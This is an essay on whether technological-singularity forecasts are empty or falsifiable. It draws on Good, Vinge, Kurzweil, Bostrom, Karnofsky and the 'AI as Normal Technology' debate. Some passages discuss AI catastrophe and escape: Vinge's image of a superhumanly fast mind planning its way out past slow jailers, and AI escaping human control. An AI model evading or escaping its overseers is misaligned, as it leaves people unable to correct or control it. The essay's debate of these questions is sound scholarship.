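# Are predictions of a technological singularity empty? Unpredictability, vagueness and falsifiability

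## What do singularity theses say, and why are they called empty?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future point when technological change becomes so fast that human life no longer resembles what came before. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no usable value, usually because it goes to infinity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the function in this case is the rate of progress. A singularity thesis is any claim that technological change will accelerate until it transforms human affairs beyond what ordinary extrapolation can predict.

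People who hold such theses often add that nobody can foresee the world after a singularity, and that it may be a catastrophe or a paradise. Critics answer that a claim that allows both outcomes is not a forecast. Whether they are right depends a good deal on whose thesis they mean. The statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each proposed a well-known one, and the three do not agree.

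### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine". Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. (Later writers mostly say "superintelligence", meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work.) From the definition the argument takes only a few steps:

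1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer of machines than any human, and could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and could do the same again.
5. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and leaves human intelligence far behind.
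6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

If the machine exists, it is by definition a better designer than we are. The second half of step 3 is less certain. Since humans built the first machine, a better designer should be able to improve on it, but the next improvement may be far harder than the last.

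Step 5 also needs an assumption about pace. If the first new generation of machines takes a year to design and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations can be designed within two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds two. If instead every generation takes a full year and adds half as much ability as the one before, the total gain never reaches twice the first gain, however long the process runs. Good's premises are consistent with both cases, although Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come.

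Good's writing already contains both elements of the later dispute: claims about where an intelligence explosion could lead, and doubts about how much of it can be foreseen. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had described the same explosion and said that it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In the 1965 paper, Good guesses that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declines to make a similar guess about its successors: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

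### Vinge's wall

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, told a symposium co-sponsored by NASA that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arise, any one of which would be enough. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. The link between people and computers might grow so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades.

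Vinge argued from an analogy with evolution that everything would then speed up. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such experiments much faster still would bring a change as great as the one from animals to humans, and that they could use their speed to create even more intelligent successors. He also thought that if this could happen, it would, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country that banned it would only hand the lead to someone else.

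In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching singularity beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, only faster, and insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Vinge also saw it as the reason science-fiction writers were running into an "opaque wall across the future". Vinge offered only analogies for the period just after the event. The physical extinction of humanity was one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest. Another was a universe "filled with benevolent gods", which Vinge called a wonderful dream but did not expect anyone to bring about by building rules into the machines.

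In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments from thirteen people in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In response to their questions, Vinge reduced his thesis to two claims. The first was that the creation of superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the second was that progress would then become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Vinge added that the thesis did not require anything to become infinite. This is much weaker than claiming that progress would be impossible to understand, though Vinge admitted that he still had an intuition in favour of the stronger version.

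### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) begins from historical trends. The law covers any evolutionary process, including technology, which Kurzweil considers a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage supplies the tools for the next, so progress speeds up. For example, engineers drew the first computers on paper and now design new ones on computers. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more effective, which accelerates progress further.

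An obvious objection is that this sort of growth always runs out of something, as rabbits in a new country run out of food. Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, granted this for any single technology, which follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then fast, then levelling off. But he argued that another technology is usually ready to replace it, so a series of S-curves produces exponential growth overall. By about 1960, for example, engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, but transistors were already used in portable radios.

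Kurzweil's simplest model relates the computing power that a dollar buys, V, to the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, W. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, so W grows at a rate proportional to its own size, that is, exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil saw this pattern in the record of 49 calculating machines and computers, with speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time of the essay.

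Kurzweil then moved from this to progress in general, whose rate supposedly doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. That figure follows if the first decade runs at twice the starting pace and each later decade at twice the pace of the one before. Ten decades then bring 20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 years of progress, or 20,460 in all. (The same rule gives a century of progress in the first 25 years: 20, plus 40, plus half of 80.) But it is hard to say what a "year of progress" consists of, because there is no measure of progress as a whole comparable to calculations per dollar.

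A curve of this kind never reaches infinity. Kurzweil acknowledged that the growth rates stay finite, and said that the change will look like a break in history to people who cannot keep up. He also argued that humans have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. He made many in the essay, including that most intelligence will be nonbiological, that most experience will take place in virtual reality, and that the resulting civilisation will still be human.

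### One word, several claims

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 discussion, observed that Vinge seemed to hold three distinct beliefs. The first, which Bostrom called Verticality, is that technological change will become extremely fast. The second, Superintelligence, is that minds far beyond the human level will exist. The third, Unpredictability, is that nobody can know or understand beforehand what the world will be like after a singularity.

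These need not occur together. Factories that assembled goods molecule by molecule might greatly speed up progress without superintelligence. Superintelligence might arrive so gradually that no year looked much stranger than the one before. Or superintelligence and much faster progress might both come suddenly and leave a world that people had partly foreseen. Bostrom asked whether we should say in that last case that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. The question is purely verbal, as Bostrom said, but people who have not settled it will misunderstand one another. Vinge replied that Verticality was only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence, and so not part of the core.

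Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, offered a different classification in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorting people who talk about the singularity into three schools. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more of it than our linear intuitions suggest | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can date new technologies with fair precision | Kurzweil |
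| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make minds smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

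The strong form of the intelligence explosion depends on how many further improvements each improvement leads to on average, much as a nuclear chain reaction depends on how many further fissions each fission causes. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement yields ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) and the process dies out. At 1.1, it keeps growing until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky noticed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, extrapolating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 conflicts with both of the other schools if smarter-than-human machines arrive before then. Believers in the event horizon hold that nobody can outguess such machines, so nobody can predict what their chips will be like. Believers in the intelligence explosion expect progress to outpace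 the old curve once the designers think at the speed of transistors. Those two schools also conflict with each other, because the claim that the new minds will push on to superintelligence is itself a prediction of what they will do.

A thesis can keep both the curve and the horizon if the curve stops where the horizon begins. Vinge did roughly this, using the hardware trend to date the arrival of superhuman intelligence and analogy for everything later. Kurzweil extended the curve further, predicting in his 2001 essay that one cent would buy the computing power of the whole human race around 2059, fourteen years after the 2045 date he gives elsewhere for the singularity. A thesis that combines Kurzweil's later dates with Vinge's impenetrable horizon contradicts itself, because it extends a smooth curve into a period it treats as unpredictable.

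### The charge

Critics who call singularity theses empty rarely set the reasoning out in full. It comes to this:

1. According to the singularity thesis, nobody can predict what the world will be like afterwards.
2. The thesis allows for both human extinction and unheard-of abundance.
3. A claim that fits every outcome rules out nothing.
4. So the singularity thesis predicts nothing.

Premise 3 rests on the idea that a claim's content is what it rules out. "It will rain in Oslo tomorrow between noon and one" rules out a dry hour, while "It will rain in Oslo tomorrow or it won't" rules out nothing, because it is true whatever the weather. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, so an empty claim is unfalsifiable.

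Premise 1 is true of some singularity theses but not others (Kurzweil rejects it outright). The underlying question is whether people can predict anything about minds smarter than their own. Premise 2 fits Good and Vinge well enough. Premise 3 is about every outcome, but extinction and abundance are only two, so the argument needs some reason to think that "either catastrophe or utopia" covers them all. Believers can also make premise 3 true by reinterpreting a thesis whenever the evidence turns against it, until it fits every outcome. All four lines of the argument depend on there being a single singularity thesis, worded definitely enough to test.

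The conclusion that singularity predictions are empty has to account for the specific predictions people have made. They have given exact dates for singularities, forecast the decade in which superhuman machines would arrive, and named signs that should appear beforehand. Even if the conclusion is wrong, forecasters face another difficulty, because some of the possible outcomes would leave nobody to score the forecast.

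People also call a claim "empty" when they mean that it has some other fault, such as vagueness or ambiguity. A claim is vague when it depends on a term with borderline cases that no further fact would settle, such as how fast change has to be before it counts as a singularity. A vague claim can still be refuted, as a warm January would refute "The winter will be harsh". A claim is ambiguous when a word in it has several distinct meanings. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were trying to clear up this kind of confusion about "singularity". Hanson was trying to avoid it in a 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky under the heading *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, by asking only about Vinge's concept and leaving aside the "elephant that becomes all things to all people".

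Other claims have content but can't be tested yet. Nobody can yet refute the claim that a machine will far surpass every human in every intellectual activity by 2100, but it will be easy to refute in 2100 if no such machine exists. Some claims are false rather than empty. Kurzweil's law, stated as a doubling of the rate of progress every decade, is one of these if the rate has not doubled that often.

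A claim cannot be both empty and false, because a false claim rules out something that turned out to be true. A critic who calls the singularity unfalsifiable and also says that history has refuted it is either making a mistake or talking about two different claims. It is quite possible that the critic means two claims, since Bostrom lists three and Yudkowsky lists six, but then the critic has to say which one is unfalsifiable and which one has been refuted.

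## Does "either catastrophe or utopia" rule anything out?

The idea that a claim's content is what it rules out comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper, in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, describes scientists as people who put forward statements and test them step by step, and there is no point in a test that nothing could fail. Content comes in degrees. "All swans are white" forbids black swans, and "All birds are white" forbids black swans and crows too, so the claim about birds has more content. (Both are false, but anyone with a window can refute the one about birds.)

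Joining two claims with "or" usually produces a claim that rules out less than either one alone. "There will be a catastrophe by 2060" rules out a utopia and an ordinary world, while "there will be a utopia by 2060" rules out a catastrophe and an ordinary world. "There will be one or the other by 2060" rules out only the ordinary world, since that is the only outcome both claims exclude.

How much "either catastrophe or utopia" rules out depends on how broadly the two words are defined. If a catastrophe is any world worse than today's and a utopia is any world better, the claim rules out only a world exactly as good as today's, which nobody expected. The claim rules out every kind of world people have lived in so far if a catastrophe has to kill most of humanity and a utopia has to end poverty and disease.

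Other claims of this form rule out different things. *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, an essay on animal welfare, allows two plausible futures, one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. This is compatible with an ordinary 2060, since AI progress may have slowed down, but it rules out a world that has transformative AI and still has factory farms.

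Some people mean only that *if* a singularity happens, a catastrophe or a utopia will follow. An ordinary 2060 wouldn't be evidence against that, because the singularity may not have happened yet. A singularity with an ordinary aftermath couldn't refute it either, because a singularity transforms human affairs by definition. The conditional claim rules out only a world that is changed beyond recognition but is neither wonderful nor terrible. It isn't quite empty, but its critics are mostly right. The version worth testing predicts a catastrophe or a utopia by a specific date.

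### Deadlines and probabilities

Nobody can refute the claim that a singularity will happen some day. Whether it is 2045 or 3045, believers can reply that it hasn't happened yet, because no finite number of years without a singularity rules out a later one. One singularity would refute the opposite claim, that none will ever happen, but no number of years without one could prove it.

Adding "by 2045" makes the claim falsifiable, provided people agree beforehand on what would count as a singularity. Reaching 2046 without one would then contradict it. An earlier deadline also gives the claim more content, because "by 2045" rules out everything that "by 2060" rules out, plus a singularity that first arrives in the fifteen years between.

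Careful forecasters mostly give a probability instead of a flat yes, and no outcome strictly contradicts a probability between 0 and 1. For example, *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) quotes Good, who thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't strictly contradict his estimate, because he had left some probability for that outcome.

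The outcome can count against Good's forecast by comparison with someone else's. Good gave a century without such a machine a probability below 50%. If a rival had given it 95%, the likelihood ratio between them would be more than 1.9 in the rival's favor. Ratios from independent forecasts multiply, so a run of failures can count heavily against a forecaster. Suppose someone gives a 90% probability to each of ten unrelated events, and none of them happens. If those probabilities were right, the chance of this result was one in ten billion. Nobody would go on believing this forecaster, even though the result is logically consistent with the forecasts.

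A claim can also be untestable because the evidence is out of reach. Before a Soviet probe photographed the far side of the Moon in 1959, nobody could check a claim about mountains there. Popper would still have called the claim falsifiable. The encyclopedia article *Falsifiability* explains that he required only a logical contradiction between a claim and some possible observation, whether or not anyone could make that observation yet. A claim about superhuman machines in 2060 is similar, because it can't be checked yet but could be contradicted by what people observe that year. A claim about "some day" is different because it gives no year in which to check it.

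The possibility of human extinction doesn't make "catastrophe or utopia by 2060" untestable either. Extinction would leave nobody to confirm the forecast, but if the world were still ordinary in 2060, people would be around to see that the forecast was wrong.

### Two forecasts for 2060

An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence each outcome would provide. Thesis S gives catastrophe a probability of 45% by the end of 2060, utopia 45%, and an ordinary world 10%. Its rival, N, gives them 3%, 2% and 95%. Suppose catastrophe and utopia have the narrow meanings above, "ordinary" covers everything else, and a reader starts out thinking S and N equally likely.

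| The world in 2060 | Probability on S | Probability on N | Likelihood ratio | Belief in S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 45% | 3% | 15 to 1 for S | 93.8% |
| Utopia | 45% | 2% | 22.5 to 1 for S | 95.7% |
| Ordinary | 10% | 95% | 9.5 to 1 for N | 9.5% |

The last figure comes from multiplying the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what happened if that hypothesis were true. The results are 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 for S and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for N, and 0.05 is about 9.5% of their total, 0.525. By the same calculation, someone who began 90% sure of S would be 48.6% sure of it by the end of an ordinary 2060.

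An ordinary 2060 would count heavily against S, which could not happen if S fitted every outcome equally well. If its supporters dropped the 10% and said that the world will certainly end up at one extreme or the other, an ordinary 2060 would refute them.

A 2060 deadline makes S testable in 2060, but testing it earlier requires believers to say how the probability is spread over the years before. If the chance of an extreme is the same every year from the end of 2026, S implies an annual chance of about 6.5%, which leaves a 10% chance of an ordinary world after 34 years, while N implies about 0.15%. Each ordinary year then counts roughly 1.07 to 1 against S, and ten of them count about 1.9 to 1. But believers in S might put nearly all the probability in the 2050s, on the grounds that change accelerates and the biggest changes will come last. Ordinary years in the 2030s would then be almost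 no evidence against S.

S assigns catastrophe and utopia the same probability, so someone deciding whether to speed up AI research or stop it can't use S to tell which to expect. A third thesis, D, might assign 80% to catastrophe, 10% to utopia and 10% to an ordinary world. An ordinary 2060 wouldn't favor either thesis over the other, since both assign it a probability of 10%. A utopia would favor S by 4.5 to 1, and a catastrophe would favor D by about 1.8 to 1.

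The charge of emptiness is therefore right about one question and wrong about another. It is fair to complain that S doesn't tell us whether to be afraid. But it does tell us not to count on an ordinary old age, which matters to anyone paying into a pension. (It may even show up in interest rates, since people who expect either extreme have less reason to save.)

### Why expect an extreme at all?

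S has content, but that doesn't make it plausible. Anyone who puts 90% on the extremes needs to give a reason, and the best-known general arguments are about the very long run.

A forecaster can reasonably be more confident about the distant future than about 2060 if, as Bostrom argues, predictability doesn't always fade with distance. An hour into a journey, a traveller might be almost anywhere, but after five hours she will predictably be at her destination. The forecaster also doesn't have to pick out a single future, because in Bostrom's view being able to rule out even one scenario is a degree of predictability.

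Bostrom sorts the possible futures of humanity into four families:

- Extinction, where humanity dies out and nothing replaces it.
- Recurrent collapse, where civilisation falls, recovers and falls again, without end.
- Plateau, where technology levels off at the present level or not radically far above it.
- Posthumanity, where at least one basic feature of human life, such as life expectancy, population size or control over what people experience, changes radically.

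In two of the families of scenarios, recurrent collapse and plateau, people remain within what Bostrom calls the human condition. He argues that neither is likely to last.

Recurrent collapse needs a mechanism that brings down every advanced civilisation but never wipes out the species. Each cycle also carries some chance of ending the pattern, either by extinction or by a breakthrough to posthumanity. If that chance is 5% every time, the probability that the pattern survives 100 cycles is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The pattern can last for ever only if the chance of it ending shrinks fast enough. If that chance starts at 5% and halves with each cycle, for example, the probability that the cycles never end is about 90%. But it is hard to see why it would shrink like that.

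A plateau would require something to halt technological progress everywhere and permanently. Bostrom sees no law of physics that forbids a posthuman condition. If reaching it takes a great many feasible steps, that would only delay it. People might decide to stop, but their decision would have to hold in every country and every underground laboratory for tens of thousands of years. A surveillance system able to enforce the decision might change human life so much that the result counted as posthuman anyway. Bostrom does think a plateau could outlast a pattern of collapses, because a very stable political system might manage to prevent change.

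Extinction is permanent, so the probability that it has happened by a given date can only rise as the date gets later. The same is true of the probability of having reached posthumanity at some point by that date, although a posthuman civilisation could later regress.

Even if all of this is right, it is a different claim from "catastrophe or utopia". Posthumanity might be miserable. Bostrom writes "technological development" rather than "progress" because more powerful technology doesn't have to make things better. Posthumanity also doesn't require a singularity. Bostrom draws both a sudden climb into it and a slow one, which could take many centuries.

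The argument from economic growth looks more precise. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky starts from growth of 2% a year, roughly the current rate in the richest economies. At that rate the world economy would double every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom in the galaxy would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

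Karnofsky concludes that today's economic growth of a few per cent a year is temporary and will be followed by stagnation, explosion, collapse or perhaps something else. An explosion would be short, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within about 20 years.

Some readers objected that a growing economy needn't use more matter, since people could keep inventing better ways to live with the same atoms. Karnofsky defends the limit against this objection in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Making better use of each atom could sustain 2% growth only if the improvement continued to an almost unimaginable degree.

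*This Can Go On, Pt. 1* gives a more damaging reply. It accepts that 2% annual growth for 8,200 years is not feasible, but points out that a small change in the rate matters a lot. At 0.1% a year, the economy would be only about 3,600 times its present size after 8,200 years, and would take around 160,000 years to grow by a factor of 10^70. Growth could fall from 2% to 0.1% over several centuries without any single year being remarkable. Karnofsky would call that stagnation, so one of his three futures is an ordinary world. His arithmetic shows that the present growth rate can't continue indefinitely, but it leaves open a future between catastrophe and utopia.

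It also leaves the date open. If 2% growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 8,200 years, the chance of its ending by 2060 would be 34 in 8,200, or about 0.4%. Spreading the probability evenly is arbitrary, but it shows how little the limit contributes to S's 90%. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now*, Karnofsky responds to the objection "Call me in a few thousand years" by trying to look at the charts as an observer billions of years old would, for whom a few thousand years is a very short time. That may be a good reason to find our own period peculiar, but someone asking about 2060 needs to distinguish it from dates thousands of years later.

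Karnofsky concludes from the arithmetic only that ours is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be, with some chance of being the fastest or the last. Both S and N are compatible with that. To support S, believers also need evidence about particular technologies and how soon they will arrive, and most of them focus on AI.

### The case for an ordinary world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy profoundly, but over decades.

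They base this on how a technology spreads. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use the products, and eventually whole industries reorganise around them. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the invention. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners who replaced steam with electricity gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

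Improvement is slower still when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving produces better data, but that has taken more than two decades because it isn't safe to let cars learn by crashing.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their picture as "the median outcome" and decline to give probabilities. They think probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper basis, because there is no record of similar events to count and no precise model to calculate from. But calling an outcome the median is a weak claim. Ordered from worst to best, S's outcomes are 45% catastrophe, 10% ordinary and 45% utopia. The median is the point with half the probability on each side, so even a believer in S can agree that the median outcome is ordinary. Narayanan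 and Kapoor certainly mean more than that, but we have to look at their specific predictions to see how much more.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and that good human forecasters are already close to that limit. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

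Scott Alexander criticized this in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. (The same group published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of them disastrous.) Alexander argued that evolution never selected our ancestors for skill at forecasting contests, so it would be strange if humans had reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they had never meant a biological maximum. They said people forecast better as their data, training and tools, including AI, improve.

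That reply is reasonable, but it could make the prediction empty. If human forecasters may use any AI, they can copy the machine's answers and never do worse than it does. The prediction rules something out only if "simple automated tools" means tools much simpler than the system the forecasters are competing against.

Another passage in the guide should trouble critics of the singularity. Narayanan and Kapoor restate their core thesis that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which gives society many chances to shape them. They say many readers already share this view, which makes the thesis "almost tautological" to them and "a very weak claim". They advise readers not to become more sceptical of it if someone announces a breakthrough tomorrow. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 when asked, and add that human choices could still lead to radically different futures, including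 the one in *AI 2027*.

A thesis that is compatible with any breakthrough, and with the future its rival predicts, seems open to much the same criticism as Vinge's. Narayanan and Kapoor do have a reason for limiting their predictions. They think people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. This is close to Popper's argument that nobody can foresee knowledge that nobody yet has. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

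The clearest commitment came in November 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if companies develop and deploy such systems within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. The middle course therefore does rule something out, and what happens by the mid-2030s should do much to settle who was right.

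Earlier years will be less informative. Several of the authors had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and they were surprised to find none. Both sides expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. When two theses give an observation the same probability, its likelihood ratio is 1 to 1, so it isn't evidence for either thesis over the other. Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If algorithms count as science, that forecast has already failed. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had, with no human input, found the core of a new algorithm for a famous logic problem. But the failure does little to favor either side, because both had made the forecast, though the *AI 2027* authors said they agreed with it "only barely".

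An exchange in 2026 exposed a gap in the case for a middle outcome. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was normal. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. By their account, Thompson agreed that the economy so far looked normal, with average growth and unemployment below 5%, but not that the dangers were normal too. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that these are separate arguments. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise itself around a new technology, but an attacker can use it without reorganising.

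Slow adoption is a good reason to cut S's 45% for utopia, since abundance depends on changes in factories, hospitals and planning offices, but it is a much weaker reason to cut the 45% for catastrophe. To justify the second cut, Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that defenders can use AI as well as attackers can, and that societies can prepare by protecting computer systems and screening orders for dangerous biological materials. Someone who accepted the argument about slow adoption but not the one about defence would end up closer to D than to N.

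### "Catastrophe unless"

Many people who expect either catastrophe or utopia think the outcome depends on what humans do first. Good's early remark that machines might bring utopia or extermination was conditional in this way, since he wanted designers to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Bostrom thinks conditional predictions, of the form "if x is done, y will result", are worth improving, because there may be traps that people can avoid only if they see them coming.

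A conditional forecast can restore exactly the content that S lacks. Let X be some definite measure, say a treaty that limits the training of large AI models and comes into force by 2035. Thesis C gives these probabilities for 2060:

| | Catastrophe | Utopia | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| If X is in force | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| If X is not in force | 80% | 10% | 10% |

If X has an even chance of coming into force, the overall probability of catastrophe is half of 10% plus half of 80%, which is 45%. Utopia also comes to 45%, and an ordinary world to 10%, which are the same numbers as S's. Critics who hear only these totals can't tell whether a forecaster who says "45% catastrophe, 45% utopia" has no idea what decides between them, or has a definite idea and is unsure only whether X will come into force.

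C can also be tested in ways that S can't. If the treaty comes into force, the probability of catastrophe is 10% under C, but 45% for someone who accepts S's numbers and thinks the treaty irrelevant. If catastrophe then follows, the outcome favours that person's view over C by 4.5 to 1. If utopia follows instead, the outcome favours C by about 1.8 to 1.

If the treaty comes into force, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so that forecast goes untested. Programmers had the same problem after warning that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 unless owners fixed how the machines stored dates. Owners made the repairs, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs were needed. They can at least compare countries that did a lot of repair work with countries that did much less. With a singularity there would probably be only one case, but forecasters could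 still test the theory behind the warning on smaller cases, such as whether a given safety method works on existing machines.

None of this makes a warning empty. A warning becomes empty when its condition is loose enough to fit any outcome. Someone who says "There will be a catastrophe unless humanity acts wisely" can言 conclude that humanity was unwise if the catastrophe comes and wise if it doesn't. "Unless the machines are safe" has the same fault if "safe" just means that they don't cause a catastrophe. In both cases, people judge whether the condition was met by looking at the outcome they were supposed to predict.

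Sceptics also make predictions that can be excused if they seem to fail. Early in their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that policymakers must either "invest heavily" in resilience or be forced into more drastic and less effective measures. They don't say how much to invest or by when, so if drastic measures come, anyone can say that the investment wasn't heavy enough. They also call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction. If AI does escape human control, somebody will have to decide whether the prediction was wrong or people failed to follow the prescription.

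A forecast can have a clear condition and still be impossible to refute. Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He says that this is not a tautology, and he is right, because it would be false if some possible technology were so difficult that nobody ever managed to build it. But the conjecture has no deadline, so however long people try and fail, its defenders can say that people need more time. If people give up, development has ceased and the condition no longer holds.

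To remove the escape clause from "catastrophe unless we do X", whoever gives the warning has to say in advance what would count as doing X, by what date it must be done, and who will judge whether it was. They also need to give a deadline for the catastrophe and its probability with and without X. "Catastrophe by 2060 unless the treaty is in force by 2035" meets most of these requirements. If the treaty is not in force by 2035 and no catastrophe has happened by the end of 2060, the warning will have been wrong.

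## Can anything be predicted about minds smarter than our own?

The first premise of the charge is that nobody can predict what the world will be like after a singularity. It comes from Vinge, who gave several reasons for it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), the text of his NASA talk, describes the singularity as a point where people must discard their models of the world, and relies mainly on a comparison with animals.

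By "weak superhumanity" Vinge meant a mind like ours that runs faster, which is easy enough to picture. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, a year of your planning would take about half a minute of their time, and you would probably find a way out. "Strong superhumanity" means a better kind of mind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it wouldn't, imagining ourselves sped up tells us little about minds as far above ours as ours are above a dog's. In a 2008 conversation, published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), the animal was a goldfish, which could not understand what the two men were doing that afternoon.

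Vinge also doubted that the new minds would be individuals. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, or grow and shrink to fit the problem at hand. Our ideas of good and evil assume separate, lasting minds that exchange information slowly through speech and writing, so Vinge thought the new era would be too different to fit them. The claim "if there is a singularity, a catastrophe or a utopia will follow" rules out only a singularity followed by neither, and Vinge's new era is close to that. Vinge's description is also fairly specific for an era that supposedly can't be predicted.

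### The 1998 debate

Hanson invited 34 people to the 1998 discussion, and after the thirteen commentators had finished, anyone could join in on a mailing list. Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever equal humans, but this group mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Bostrom called unpredictability a very strong claim. If it were true, there would be no reason to try to make a singularity go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help. Vinge had come close to admitting this in his essay. He compared people to someone standing above an avalanche who could choose where to nudge the snow, and added that the right nudge might not be clear.

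Bostrom's argument shows that hardly anyone acts on the claim, but not that the claim is false, because the truth may be discouraging. People who write safety rules for AI, or try to give machines good values, assume that some choices make some outcomes more likely. Optimists are no more consistent. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Will technology help us transcend the human condition* observes that people usually hear "literally anything might happen" as good news, though it is neither good news nor bad.

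Bostrom then suggested that anyone who knew a superintelligence's values could predict roughly where the world was heading, because its technology would be advanced enough to make the world match them. He expected the first superintelligence to get its values from whoever built it, and thought that only a fairly small number of values were plausible. Each would define what he called an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what that value favours. On this "track hypothesis", history might take any of several tracks, but once on one, it would follow it to the end.

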